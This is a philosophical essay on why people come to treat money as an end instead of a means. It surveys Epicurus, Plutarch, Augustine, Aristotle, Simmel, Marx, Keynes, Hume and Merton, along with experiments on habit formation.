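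Epicurus's limit on wealth follows from his account of pleasure. Eating removes the pain of hunger, and bread does this as well as a banquet. Once the pain has gone, more or finer food can vary the pleasure but not increase it. The wealth a person needs is therefore whatever keeps away hunger, thirst and cold, which is usually not much. A man who thinks that every extra dish adds to his pleasure has no reason to stop at any amount. In the *Vatican Sayings* (2010, in Peter Saint-Andre's translation), Epicurus denies that the stomach is insatiable. The false belief that the stomach needs endless filling is what has no limit.

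Epicurus allowed luxury, and in a letter to his follower Menoeceus he says that the people who enjoy it most are those who need it least. He divides desires into those that are natural and necessary, those that are natural but unnecessary, and those that come from groundless opinion. An unnecessary desire does no harm if it is easy to satisfy and a person doesn't suffer when it goes unmet. If he works himself to exhaustion to satisfy one, Epicurus takes this as a sign that the effort comes from a groundless opinion.

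Epicurus comes closest to describing a means that has become an end when he discusses fame. Some people want others to admire them because they think it will make them safe. Epicurus says they get what they originally wanted only if they are safe, however famous they become.

But safety is also a difficulty for Epicurus's own view. One of the *Vatican Sayings* is that the happiest people are not hungry, thirsty or cold, and are confident of staying that way. Epicurus can explain how much bread would satisfy a hungry woman today, but not how much she would need to save to be confident about the next thirty years, because she could always imagine a longer famine or a more expensive illness. He allows that wealth gives some protection, but he relies more on friends, who can help in a crisis that nobody foresaw. That is sensible advice, but it would be less useful to someone whose friends were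 as poor as she was. His claim that natural wealth is easy to get was also probably false for many people in his own time.

### Plutarch's misers

A miser may eat less than he needs, so Epicurus's remarks about the stomach don't explain him very well. Plutarch examines him more closely in *De Cupiditate Divitiarum* ("On the Love of Wealth"), which begins with Hippomachus, a trainer of athletes, who heard people praising a tall man with long arms as a promising boxer. Hippomachus agreed that the man would do well if winning meant reaching a prize hung up high. Plutarch says that people who admire great estates and piles of money would likewise be right if happiness were for sale.

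Most desires lead people to what satisfies them, as when a glutton eats or a drunkard drinks. The miser's desire is unusual because it makes him get money and then stops him from using it. Plutarch compares such people to the donkeys that carry firewood for a bath-house, which are always covered in smoke and ash but never get a bath.

Misers often say they are saving for their children. Plutarch doubts that this does the children much good, since a father who teaches his son to value money above everything is likely to make him a miser too. He compares these fathers to mice that eat the ore in gold mines, so nobody can recover the gold until the mice are dead.

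Plutarch also describes rich people who spend only when others are watching. When such a man dines alone with his wife, he uses ordinary cups and leaves the gold ones in the cupboard. Plutarch concludes that he wants the gold cups for the audience, since he can do without them in private. The miser, by contrast, would rather nobody knew what he had.

Plutarch's explanation is that both kinds of people have bad judgement, which more money will not cure. This is close to the Stoic view, though as a Platonist he often argued against the Stoics. His description of the miser is more convincing than his explanation, because a mistaken opinion about the value of money would not by itself stop anyone from spending it on a cloak.

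### Augustine on use and enjoyment

Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa in the late fourth and early fifth centuries, explained miserliness by what the miser loves. In the first book of *On Christian Doctrine*, he distinguishes using a thing (*uti*) from enjoying it (*frui*). To enjoy a thing is to hold on to it with love for its own sake, while to use a thing is to direct it towards getting what one loves, provided that what one loves is worth loving. Enjoyment in this sense is more than pleasure, since a person can also take pleasure in a thing they treat as a means.

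Augustine imagines travellers who can be happy only in their own country and need carriages and ships to get home. If they start to love the ride, they will no longer want to arrive quickly, and may forget the place where they would have been happy. For Augustine, the home country is God, whom alone we should enjoy, and everything else in the world is to be used on the way to him.

Augustine gives a general account of wrongdoing in the thirtieth of his *Eighty-Three Different Questions*. He argues that all human vice consists in wanting to enjoy what we should use and to use what we should enjoy, while virtue consists in enjoying and using the right things. He adds that animals can enjoy food, but only a rational being can use something, because using a thing means directing it towards an end.

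The miser enjoys what he should use. In *The City of God*, Augustine describes people who also make the opposite mistake. They want to enjoy money and use God, because they worship God in order to get rich. Such a person could sincerely believe that God is the highest good and still pray only for a better harvest. Augustine's account fits him better than the Stoic one does, because it doesn't require him to hold a false opinion about money.

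The account has an awkward consequence. If we should enjoy only God, it seems that we should merely use our friends and children. Augustine himself asks whether we should love other people for their own sake, and answers that we should love them for the sake of something else. He reasons that we expect whatever we love for its own sake to make us happy, and no human being can do that for another. He says that we should not even love ourselves for our own sake.

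Augustine says that God uses us too, and since God needs nothing, that use is entirely for our benefit. Using a neighbour in this sense can therefore include wanting what is good for her, unlike the schemer's use of a woman as a tool. The man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage is a rough comparison, since he wouldn't accept another ring in its place.

Later in the same book, Augustine softens his language. Paul writes in the New Testament that he hopes to enjoy his friend Philemon "in the Lord", and Augustine accepts that we can enjoy one another in God. When we do, he says, we are really enjoying God. If we delight in a friend but refer that delight to God, we are still using the friend, and we enjoy him only in a loose sense.

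This answers the charge that Augustine would have us exploit people, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint that a friend wants to be loved for himself. That complaint remains because Augustine asks whether we love a person for his own sake or for the sake of something else, as if it could not be both. Glaucon and Aristotle thought that people could love some things in both ways, and a Christian could say the same about a friend. Augustine would probably reply that only God can give lasting happiness, and that people who look for it in a friend will lose it when the friend dies.

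### Boethius and the need for guards

Boethius, a Roman statesman, wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy* in prison in the 520s while awaiting execution. He was a Christian, but he argues without appealing to scripture. Philosophy, in the form of a woman, visits his cell and tells him that all people want happiness but look for it in the wrong places. She says people chase riches because they think the highest good is to lack nothing.

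In the third book of *The Consolation of Philosophy*, Lady Philosophy asks Boethius whether he was ever free from worry when he was rich. He can't remember a time when he was, because he always wanted something he didn't have or had something he didn't want. Since he still lacked something, his wealth had not made him self-sufficient.

She then argues that wealth creates new needs, and so makes a rich man depend on other people when it was supposed to make him independent. Nothing about money prevents others from taking it by force or fraud, so he needs guards and courts that he would not need if he had nothing to steal.

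In *The Consolation of Philosophy*, Philosophy anticipates Boethius's objection that the rich can at least eat when they are hungry. She grants this, but replies that hunger comes back every day, so riches can relieve want without ending it. She adds that nature needs only a little, while greed is never satisfied, which is close to Epicurus's view.

The argument about guards is good but limited. A moderately rich man may need very little protection, and the poor also need courts. The argument shows that wealth cannot make anyone completely self-sufficient, which is enough for Philosophy's claim that wealth is not the highest good. She doesn't show that a man with guards and a full larder lacks more than a man with neither.

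In Boethius's *Consolation of Philosophy*, Lady Philosophy says that people make the mistake of dividing something that is really one. Self-sufficiency, power, respect, fame and joy all belong together in true happiness, she argues, but people try to get them separately. A man who cares only about money gives up pleasures and honours to keep it, and still doesn't get the self-sufficiency he wanted it for. She concludes that only God has all these things at once. A reader could accept what she says about the man without accepting that power and joy are the same thing.

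### Aquinas on natural and artificial wealth

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas asks in the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 2, article 1) whether happiness consists in wealth. He takes from Aristotle the distinction between natural and artificial wealth. Natural wealth meets natural needs, through things such as food, drink, clothes, vehicles and houses. Artificial wealth is money, which people invented to make exchange easier and to measure the value of things for sale.

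Aquinas argues that we want natural wealth because it supports human life, so it exists for our sake and can't be our final end. We want money only to buy natural wealth, so it is even further from the final end. Like Aristotle, Aquinas doesn't argue separately against the miser.

He then answers three arguments on the other side:

- The Bible says that all things obey money, which suggests that money has the greatest hold on people. Aquinas replies that this is the opinion of fools, who know only the goods that money can buy. We should ask the wise about what is good, just as we ask people with a healthy palate about how food tastes.
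- Happiness includes every good, and money seems to be able to get us everything. Aquinas replies that it can get us only what is for sale. A fool can't buy wisdom.
- The desire for the highest good never ends, and neither does the desire for riches. Aquinas replies that the desire for natural wealth does end, because nature needs only a certain amount. The desire for money has no limit, but it differs from the desire for God. The more fully people possess God, the more they love him and the less they care for anything else. When people get riches, they look down on what they have and want something else, because having it has shown them that it is not enough.

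The reply about what is for sale is the most persuasive, and it doesn't depend on religion. The last reply fits an ambitious man better than a miser, who may love the coins he already has more than any he could get.

### Remedies

None of these writers thought wealth was the final good or blamed the gold itself. They disagreed about what the final good was, and each could accuse the others of a mistake much like the miser's. Epicurus valued virtue as people value medicine, for what it does, so by his standards a Stoic who pursued it for its own sake had mistaken a means for an end. Cato replied that justice and friendship could not exist unless people wanted them for themselves. Augustine thought that even virtue became a kind of pride when people sought it only for its own sake and not for God's.

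They also disagreed about the cure. If avarice is a false judgement, as Chrysippus held, a good argument should remove it. Epicurus agreed that reasoning could drive out false beliefs, and recommended asking of every desire what will happen if it is satisfied and what will happen if it isn't. But he also told people to get used to plain food. Seneca quotes Epicurus's advice that the way to make a young man called Pythocles rich was to take away some of his desires rather than add to his money.

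Boethius thought people could correct the mistake by seeing that what they wanted from riches exists only in God. Augustine doubted that seeing this would be enough. He believed that people also have to change what they love, and that they cannot do this without God's help.

After defending the Stoic syllogisms at length, Seneca doubts that they would ever persuade the Roman people to vote for abolishing wealth, and says it would be better to attack our desires directly. He had been trying to do so himself by travelling in a plain farm cart. He approved of travelling that way, but he blushed whenever he met a grander party on the road.

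## Why is money so often taken for an end?

The false judgement described by the Stoics and the misplaced love described by Augustine could apply to anything useful, so neither fully explains why people mistake money for an end more often than other tools. Few carpenters hoard hammers, for example. Aristotle tried to explain the difference in chapters 8 to 10 of the first book of the *Politics*, beginning with how much of a tool anyone needs.

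### How much is enough?

A household needs a store of things necessary for life or useful to its members. Aristotle calls this store true riches. He quotes a poem by Solon, who was unimpressed by Croesus's treasure: "No bound to riches has been fixed for man." Aristotle disagrees, because no art needs instruments of unlimited number or size, and riches are only a collection of instruments for running a household or a state.

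In chapter 9, Aristotle adds a claim about ends, which completes the argument:

1. The purpose of an instrument fixes how much of it anyone needs. A doctor gives as much of a drug as the patient's health requires, and then stops.
2. People pursue the end of an art without limit. A doctor doesn't aim at a moderate amount of health.
3. Wealth is an instrument for living well, so a good life needs only a certain amount of it.
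4. Someone who makes money his end has no further purpose that could fix an amount, so he never has enough.

In the seventh book, Aristotle says that any useful thing has a limit, beyond which more of it either harms its owner or does him no good. An overdose of medicine is harmful, for example, and a tenth hammer is useless. Goods of the soul, such as courage and wisdom, have no such limit, because more of them is always more useful.

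The second step needs a qualification. Making something an end removes one reason for stopping, but the pursuit is endless only if the thing has no maximum. Health has a maximum, so a doctor does stop when the patient is fully healthy. A man who wants a complete set of his country's stamps for its own sake will stop when he finds the last one. Money has no maximum, since it is always possible to add another coin to a pile.

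The first step also has a gap, because a purpose limits how much money people want only if the purpose is achievable. A charity that wants to feed every hungry person in the world could use almost any sum, although it wants the money only as a means. Wanting money without limit is therefore not the same as wanting it for itself.

### Midas and the two arts

Aristotle thinks money began as a convenience. Members of a single family shared what they had, but separate families had to exchange things, such as wine for corn. When trade spread to other countries, people agreed to use something easy to carry, such as iron or silver. Once they had stamped coins, some learned to profit from exchange, and people began to think of riches as a quantity of coin.

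Others went to the opposite extreme and called coin a sham. They said its value depends on convention, and that it becomes worthless if its users switch to something else. Aristotle reports their view with some sympathy. On this view, coin can't be wealth, because a man can have plenty of it and still die of hunger, like Midas in the fable, whose greedy prayer turned everything set before him into gold.

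Most people with gold can buy bread, but Midas would starve even in a city full of bakers, because the bread would turn to gold when he touched it. A more realistic example is a rich merchant in a besieged city that has run out of flour. Both cases show that gold can't replace food, but not that gold is useless when there is food to buy.

Aristotle distinguishes two arts of getting wealth. One is part of managing a household, and it stops when the household has what it needs. The other aims to accumulate money through exchange and has no stopping point. Aquinas's contrast between natural and artificial wealth derives from this distinction. The two arts are easy to confuse because both use money. A farmer who sells wine to buy a plough and a dealer who buys wine to resell it both handle coins in the market. According to Aristotle, this confusion leads some people to conclude that the purpose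 of managing a household is to increase its money without limit, or at least never to lose any.

Aristotle calls the household's art of acquiring goods natural, but the label is not very helpful. He thinks that nature made plants and animals for human use, and he counts brigandage, and war against people he considers natural slaves, as natural ways of getting a living. He condemns retail trade as unnatural because people gain from one another by it. He condemns lending at interest most of all, because money was meant for exchange and interest uses it to produce more money. But people often find good new uses for old inventions. The argument about limits needs none of these claims about nature, since it relies only on the claim that wealth is for something.

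### Living and living well

The two arts use the same instrument, which explains how people could confuse them but not why they do. Aristotle offers two explanations. The first is that some people are concerned with living but not with living well. Their desires have no limit, so they want unlimited means of satisfying them. Xenophon's Croesus, who urged Cyrus to pile up gold because he was afraid of poverty, may have been one of them.

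Other people do aim at living well, but they think it consists of bodily pleasures. These seem to depend on property, so people who want excessive pleasure look for a skill that will supply it. If trade doesn't bring in enough, they misuse their other abilities. Courage is meant to inspire confidence, a general's skill to win victories and a doctor's to produce health, but such people turn all of them into ways of making money.

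Both explanations account for wanting more and more money, but neither quite accounts for wanting it as an end. The frightened man wants money for survival, and the pleasure-seeker wants it for banquets. Each would lose interest if he became convinced that more money wouldn't help. Yet Aristotle concludes that such men think of wealth as the end, without explaining how they come to think so.

DesRoches (2014), in *On Aristotle's Natural Limit*, considers a money-maker who says he wants endless riches for their own sake and not for pleasure. DesRoches thinks Aristotle can simply reply that wealth is merely useful. Even if that reply is correct, it doesn't explain why so many people mistake coins for an end and so few mistake ploughs for one.

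### What money has that a hammer lacks

Money can serve almost any purpose. The German sociologist Simmel, in *Philosophy of Money*, calls it the purest example of a tool because it is not tied to any particular job. He argues that a sum of money is worth more than any one thing it could buy, since its owner could also choose anything else at the same price. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer had earlier called money human happiness in the abstract, and thought that people who can no longer enjoy happiness in its concrete forms devote themselves entirely to money.

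Because money has so many uses, it is easy to lose track of what it is for. If a man keeps buying timber, his friends will ask what he is building, and it will seem odd if he doesn't know. If he keeps saving money, he can truthfully say it will come in useful without having any purpose in mind. Simmel observes that this is mainly true of the well-off. A poor family's money already has definite purposes, such as food and rent, so it is never just a means to some unspecified end.

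People can also count money. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, says that one sum of money differs from another only in its amount. Most readers have no use for a second copy of a book, but they can still use a second hundred pounds. Counting also makes it easy for people to compare themselves with their neighbours. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only if satisfying them puts us above other people. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. For example, no fixed sum would always be enough for a man who wants to be the richest person in his town.

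Simmel compares fish caught in summer, which are good to eat today but not tomorrow, with furs for the winter, which will be useful later if nothing damages them first. Money is also useful later, and as useful then as it is now, at least when prices are steady. A man who hoards silver may therefore never discover his mistake, as he would within a week if he hoarded fish.

Finally, people can always put off using their money. Keynes contrasts loving money as a means to "the enjoyments and realities of life" with loving it as a possession, which he calls "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He describes a type of man who cares so much about the distant results of his actions that he never enjoys anything now. This man loves his cat's kittens rather than his cat, and then only the kittens' kittens, and he always intends to eat his jam tomorrow.

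Keynes illustrates this with a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno*. A tailor asks a professor to pay his bill, which has been doubling for years and now stands at £2,000. The professor offers him £4,000 if he will wait another year, and the tailor agrees. The professor explains that he will never have to pay, because the tailor will keep doubling the bill until he dies.

After *n* more years the tailor will be owed

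£2,000 × 2ⁿ

which is more than £2 million after ten years. In any given year, he does better to take the money next year than to take it now. But if he follows that reasoning every year, he gets nothing. He can't find the mistake by comparing this year's sum with next year's, because next year's is always larger. He has to decide when he is going to spend the money. Even a poorly chosen date would be better than none. The woman who saved half her income for sixty years was in much the same position, since in most of those years it probably did seem sensible to save a little longer.

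### Why the purest means?

Simmel thinks we should expect people to treat money as an end, even though it is the purest of all means. He argues that the value of a goal spreads to whatever leads to it, as admiration for a poet's best work spreads to the weaker poems. Concentrating on the next step is also practical. A bricklayer who keeps thinking about the family that will live in the house will lay bricks badly. The more steps there are, the easier it is to forget their purpose, and money is a step towards nearly everything.

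On this view, the better money works as a means, the more likely people are to want it for itself. Simmel also expects this tendency to vary between societies. In ancient Greece, he says, people used money mostly to buy things they would consume, so its final purpose was close. In a modern economy, money mostly pays for production, and the final purpose is much further away. He also thinks people have desired money most intensely when religion has lost its hold on them, because money offers a similar feeling of security and of power over particular things.

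Simmel's own examples complicate the theory. He describes how Greeks and medieval Europeans valued land for itself, apart from its yield and the power it brought. In Greece, selling the family's land was an offence against both ancestors and children. Yet land has far fewer uses than money and is much harder to exchange, so purity as a means can't be the only reason a means becomes an end. The Greeks loved money too. Aristotle complained that everyone who got wealth kept increasing his hoard of coin without limit. Simmel accepts that every period has had greedy people, but he claims that the desire for money is stronger and more widespread in some periods than in others. He supports this claim with examples but gives no measurements.

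### Buying in order to sell

Marx turned Aristotle's two arts into a pair of formulas, with C for commodities, meaning goods for sale, and M for money. A peasant who sells corn and buys clothes with the proceeds follows the sequence C-M-C. A merchant who buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 follows the sequence M-C-M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increase:

M′ = M + ΔM

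| | C-M-C | M-C-M′ |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A peasant sells corn to buy clothes | A merchant buys cotton to sell it again |
| What he starts and ends with | Two different goods | Two sums of money |
| Why he bothers | He needs the clothes more than the corn | He gains £10 |
| When he has finished | When he has the clothes | Never, because he can start again with £110 |

The peasant who sells corn to buy clothes has a reason to trade even if the two are worth the same. It would be pointless for the merchant to exchange £100 for £100, so he must want a larger sum. Once he has £110, he has as much reason to increase it as he had to increase the £100. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital has no limits, and in a footnote he quotes Aristotle saying the same about the art of making money.

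Marx calls the capitalist "a rational miser". The capitalist and the miser both want endless riches, but the miser tries to get them by keeping his money out of circulation, where it earns nothing. The capitalist puts his money back in and gets more out.

Marx disagrees with Aristotle, who blames people's desires. In *Conversion of Surplus-Value into Capital*, a later chapter of the same book, Marx argues that competition compels each capitalist to keep expanding his capital just to preserve it. Suppose two men own cotton mills. One spends his profits on his family, while the other buys better machines and lowers his prices. The first man will soon have to buy better machines too, or lose his customers. He may think of money only as a means to a comfortable life, but he has to run the mill as if making money were the end. Following Seneca's advice to despise riches would do little to relieve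 this pressure unless his rival followed it too.

Organisations that don't aim at profit can come under similar pressure. In *Economics Is a Moral Science*, Klamer (2016) describes the director of an American art museum who told a seminar that his three goals were fundraising, fundraising and fundraising. Klamer says the director was swapping means for ends, since it would be strange to set up a museum to raise funds. He allows that the director was probably trying to unnerve his audience. But the director may also have known what the museum was for, and have had to spend nearly all his time keeping it open.

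Competition explains less about people than about firms. The mill owner could sell his mill and live on the proceeds, so competition doesn't explain why someone who has just sold one business for a fortune starts another. It doesn't explain the miser either, because nobody is competing with him for the coins under his bed.

Keynes suggests that societies have also encouraged the love of money because it was useful to them. Saving and reinvestment built up the capital that made people richer. He calculated that £40,000 of the treasure Francis Drake stole from Spain, invested at 3¼ per cent from 1580, would have grown by 1930 to about the value of all Britain's foreign investments. He thought people had therefore praised some of the most distasteful human qualities as virtues for two hundred years, and he expected them to need this pretence for another century. By then people in the richer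 countries would be four to eight times better off, might work only fifteen hours a week, and could admit that avarice is a vice.

Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work fifteen hours a week within a century. That century is nearly over, and the fifteen-hour week has not arrived. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* says that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. If that is right, long hours are poor evidence that people love money for itself, since many who work them may simply need the wages.

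### Needs that nobody can foresee

Aristotle's argument assumes that a household can know what it needs, but nobody knows how long they will live or whether they will fall ill. Money is especially good for meeting unknown needs, as Simmel's account of its many uses implies. Suppose a family will need either a new roof or an operation next year, but can't tell which. Buying roof tiles now would be a gamble, while money in the bank will pay for whichever they need. A large sum may therefore be worth keeping even if it is never spent.

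This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that unspent money is always wasted. It doesn't show that there is no limit, though, because the larger the reserve, the less likely its owner is to need the last part of it. Suppose there is a one in two chance that a widow will need more than £10,000 for emergencies, a one in four chance that she will need more than £20,000, and so on, with the chance halving for every further £10,000. Suppose also that a pound in an emergency is worth fifty times as much to her as a pound spent on comfort today. She should then save another pound only if

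50 × (the chance that she will need it) > 1

When she has saved £50,000, the chance that she will need the next pound is 1 in 32. Saving it is worth about 1.6 times as much as spending it, so she should keep saving. At £60,000 the chance is 1 in 64, and saving the pound is worth only about 0.8 times as much as spending it, so she should have stopped at about £56,000.

With different figures she would have stopped saving at a different point. A younger woman, or one with no family to help her, might reasonably save much more, but the limit would still come from what the money is for, as Aristotle said. The calculation also shows that an emergency a saver can imagine using up her money is a reason to save more only if it is likely enough to justify going without fuel this winter.

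The widow would never have a reason to stop saving if the value of a pound in an emergency doubled with every further £10,000 she saved, while the chance of needing it halved. For that to be true, money would have to become more and more useful as disasters got worse. Sometimes it does, as when a family has to pay to escape a war. But in many of the worst disasters there is nothing left to buy, and the widow would be like the merchant in the besieged city.

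### A shop with no last sale

A different objection concerns people who make money for a living. A shopkeeper buys oil every morning and sells it for more by the evening. She follows Marx's sequence M-C-M′, and she doesn't plan to stop after any particular sale. If Aristotle's argument counts against her, it also counts against many people who obviously know what money is for.

DesRoches argues that Aristotle would accept the woman's oil trade, because he objects only to trade unrelated to the household's needs. DesRoches admits that this leaves a puzzle, because her trade looks like the unlimited kind. He suggests Aristotle could reply that it only looks that way, since over the long run she sells oil to feed and clothe her family, which is C-M-C (commodity-money-commodity).

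This seems right, and it separates two kinds of limit that Aristotle treats as one. The shopkeeper's work has no end date, because her family will be hungry again tomorrow. But there can still be a limit on how much she needs to earn each year, and on how much of her life she should spend earning it. If her profits doubled, she might close the shop on Saturdays. Someone who had made money his end would have no reason to do so, unless resting helped him earn more later.

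Scholars disagree about where Aristotle's limit comes from. The historian S. Todd Lowry thought it operates as long as people want money only to buy things they will use. DesRoches replies that it depends on what a good life requires, whatever a person wants. A man who buys fifty houses and sleeps in each for a week uses everything he buys, so he may be within the limit on Lowry's reading, but he has almost certainly exceeded it on DesRoches's. DesRoches's interpretation fits the text better, since Aristotle says that the property needed for a good life is not unlimited. But it means that nobody can work out the limit without first deciding what a good life is.

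A good life may also include spending on other people. DesRoches considers munificence, the virtue of spending large sums well. It can take someone far beyond the needs of a household, but he says even this spending should suit the giver and the occasion. Keynes goes further and thinks it will still be reasonable to accumulate wealth for others after it has stopped being reasonable to do so for oneself. As long as some people are poor, a generous person could use far more money than any household needs.

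Aristotle was therefore wrong if he thought that everyone who makes money without limit has mistaken it for an end. The charity wants as much as it can get and the mill owner can't afford to stop, but neither has made that mistake. He was right that a purpose gives people reasons to stop, even when they can't name an exact figure. A charity should stop raising funds if it can't spend them on anyone who is hungry, and the shopkeeper should worry if she no longer has time to eat with the family she is working for. The wine dealer who wants money for itself would still want to earn his next thousand pounds even if he learned that it would do nothing for him or anyone else.

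## How does a means come to be wanted for itself?

The dealer who would want another thousand pounds even if it did nothing for anyone presumably began by wanting money for bread and firewood. Simmel's remark that the value of a goal spreads to whatever leads to it describes this change without really explaining it. One eighteenth-century explanation is that money pleases people because they have so often encountered it alongside pleasant things. Another from the same century is that it pleases them because they imagine what they could buy with it. A third explanation is that people remember that a thing is worth getting but forget why. Hardly any experiments compare these explanations directly, but several provide relevant evidence.

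### Association

In 1731, the English clergyman John Gay published a short dissertation on morality as the preface to a translation of a Latin book about the origin of evil. He believed that everyone ultimately seeks their own happiness, which made it hard to explain why people approve of kindness without thinking about what they will gain from it. The philosopher Francis Hutcheson had said that people are born with a moral sense. Gay thought they could acquire one, and since nobody is born loving money, he used the love of money to show how.

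In Gay's account, a man first notices that money brings him many advantages. He therefore takes pleasure in having it, comes to want it, and enjoys getting more. In time he stops thinking about the things he meant to buy and connects money directly with happiness. This connection can last long after money has stopped doing him any good.

The physician David Hartley turned the idea into a general theory of the mind. According to the encyclopedia entry *Gay, John (1699–1745)*, Hartley said that Gay's emphasis on association was the origin of his *Observations on Man* (1749). Hartley argued that our more complicated pleasures and pains grow out of simple bodily ones. If a child gets a sweet whenever her grandfather takes out his purse, she will come to enjoy the sight of the purse. John Stuart Mill later used the same process to defend people who want money as part of their happiness.

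Modern experiments support part of this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes some in which people could press one key for popcorn and another for M&Ms. They pressed the popcorn key more when they saw a picture that had previously come with popcorn. The picture still had this effect after researchers had made the popcorn less attractive, even though the same people chose popcorn less often when no picture was shown. A pairing can therefore keep affecting what people do after they lose interest in the reward, but it doesn't follow that they enjoyed looking at the picture.

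A more recent experiment did measure enjoyment. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, taught 107 students in Málaga to press keys for money when they saw certain abstract pictures. Some trained for one day and others for three. The researchers then announced that one of the two outcomes would now cost the students money. Both groups rated the picture that went with the loss as much less pleasant than the other. If repeated pairing had made the pictures pleasant in their own right, a single announcement should not have made so much difference. But three days of practice is very little next to a lifetime of handling money, and the students had a new reason to dislike a picture that now meant a loss.

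Association also has trouble explaining why misers keep their money. When someone buys a good dinner, the pleasure comes as he hands over the coins, so he ought to learn to love spending, as some people do. Gay could reply that the buyer already associates the coins with the thought of pleasure while he still has them. That reply relies heavily on imagination, which is central to the other eighteenth-century explanation.

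### The power to buy

In *Of property and riches*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume defines riches as the power to acquire things that please us. He counts money as riches only because of its relation to "the pleasures and conveniences of life", not because it is a hard, heavy metal.

Hume thinks that a power nobody ever uses is, strictly speaking, no power at all, but our feelings don't follow this reasoning. He isn't afraid when an enemy with a sword passes him in the street, because fear of the magistrate will restrain the man as surely as chains would. Hume would be uneasy if the man could attack him without fear of punishment, even if the attack never came. Likewise, the mere possibility of a pleasure is enough to please us.

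The miser is a harder case. He has owned his money for forty years and never used it, so experience gives him no reason to think he is any closer to the pleasures it could buy than if he had nothing. Hume answers that we judge other people by experience but are under an illusion about ourselves. Nothing prevents the miser from ordering a good dinner tonight, so he feels that he might, and he enjoys the thought almost as much as if the dinner were certain.

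This explains why people hoard money more often than hammers, because they can imagine doing much less with a hammer. It may also explain why the miser doesn't order the dinner. Once he has paid for it, he can no longer imagine spending the same coins on a horse or a voyage.

Hume's miser has less clearly mistaken a means for an end. He knows what money is for, and he enjoys having it for that reason. His mistake is about himself, because he thinks he is about to spend the money but never will. We could even say that he uses it to imagine buying things, as other people use travel books to imagine trips they won't take. Hume's account fits many people we call misers, but some of them may not want money for itself.

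Inflation provides a rough test of Hume's view. If a man's savings double and so do all prices, he can buy exactly what he could before, so his power to buy gives him no reason to be more pleased. Yet Spiller and Ariely (2020) cite research showing that people respond to the stated amounts of wages and prices even when the real amounts haven't changed. A saver who feels richer after inflation is responding to the number. But Hume allows that false reasoning can also produce the pleasure of anticipation, so he could say that the man mistakenly imagines buying twice as much. To refute Hume, we would need someone who understood inflation and was still more pleased.

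### Remembering the conclusion and losing the reason

Besides discussing association, Gay compared the way we judge actions to the way we accept propositions. He pointed out that we accept a proposition once we trace it to something we already believe, without going back to an axiom every time. In the same way, he thought, when we consider an action we stop at something we already take to be a means to happiness, without asking every time how the action will make us happy. He called these stopping points "resting places".

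Resting places save effort, like the shortcuts that Yudkowsky calls instrumental values. But suppose a woman makes it a rule to get to the station by eight to catch a train. If the timetable changes and she has forgotten about the train, she may go on hurrying for nothing, because she still follows the rule but no longer has the reasoning that could have shown her when to drop it. This explanation doesn't require her to take any pleasure in arriving at eight.

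In *Lost Purposes*, Yudkowsky doubts that a means often comes to be wanted for itself in plans people make for themselves. Someone who drives to the supermarket for chocolate and finds none doesn't keep opening and shutting the car door. He thinks the danger is greater when people learn a rule from someone else. He quotes the Japanese swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, who taught that a fighter must intend every parry, spring or strike to cut the enemy. Yudkowsky suggests that a pupil who learned to parry without learning why might not notice when the usual method won't work.

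Time probably matters as well as who made the plan. A trip to the supermarket is over in an hour, and the empty shelf makes it obvious that the plan has failed. The woman in the cold house made her own rule about saving, but in sixty years nothing has forced her to think about it again.

People are unlikely to forget that money buys things, so in that respect it is a poor example of a means whose purpose has been forgotten. But they can easily forget why they needed so much of it. The woman may no longer remember what she feared at twenty, or how much money would have made her feel safe then.

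### Rules in an office

An organisation can lose its purpose even if none of its members loses their own. Yudkowsky imagines a man whose employer pays him each time he opens a car door, because the employer can measure that, and who doesn't care whether the driver ever reaches the shop. The man hasn't come to love opening doors; he does it for the wages. Yudkowsky also describes university students who study subjects they intend to forget, knowing that they do it to get the degree they need for the job they want.

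In his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that officials can come to treat following the rules as an end, which he called the displacement of goals. A large office works only if its staff behave predictably, so it trains them to be methodical and disciplined. To ensure this, it encourages them to feel more strongly about the rules than the work requires. Their salaries and pensions also depend on a steady career without trouble. Over time, their loyalty shifts from what the rules were meant to achieve to the rules themselves.

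Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials refused him because he had spent part of that time in Antarctica, even though he was there with an American expedition.

The refusal, absurd as it looks, doesn't prove that the officials valued the rule for itself. They may have lacked the authority to make an exception, or feared losing their jobs if they made one. They may also have thought that an office should treat applicants alike, which is a reason to follow a rule even where it works badly. Merton's explanation would better fit an official who insisted on the rule even when he was free to waive it, nobody would find out, and waiving it would be unfair to no other applicant.

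Merton's theory combines a lost reason with something closer to association. The official begins with a rule that somebody else worked out, and years of training, promotion and loyalty to colleagues give the rule emotional importance of its own. If the reason were only lost, he would follow the rule without caring much about it.

### Rats that went on pressing the lever

Psychologists have a way of finding out whether an animal acts for the sake of a reward. It works as follows:

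1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The researchers make the pellets unattractive, away from the lever. They either let the rat eat as many as it wants or give it a drug that makes it feel sick after eating them.
3. They return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses. No pellets come out during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new from the results of pressing.

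When a moderately trained rat comes to dislike the food pellets it gets by pressing a lever, it presses less than a rat that still wants them. It must have learned that the lever produces pellets, and it can combine this knowledge with its new dislike of them. In 1982, Adams reported that rats with much more training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists call this a habit. On the usual theory, the sight of the lever now triggers the pressing directly, regardless of what the lever produces.

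This looks like a very simple case of a lost reason. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported the same thing in people. They taught 31 people to press keys for two kinds of snack, then had them eat one kind until they were full. Those who had practised for one day cut back on pressing for that snack, while those who had practised for three days kept pressing.

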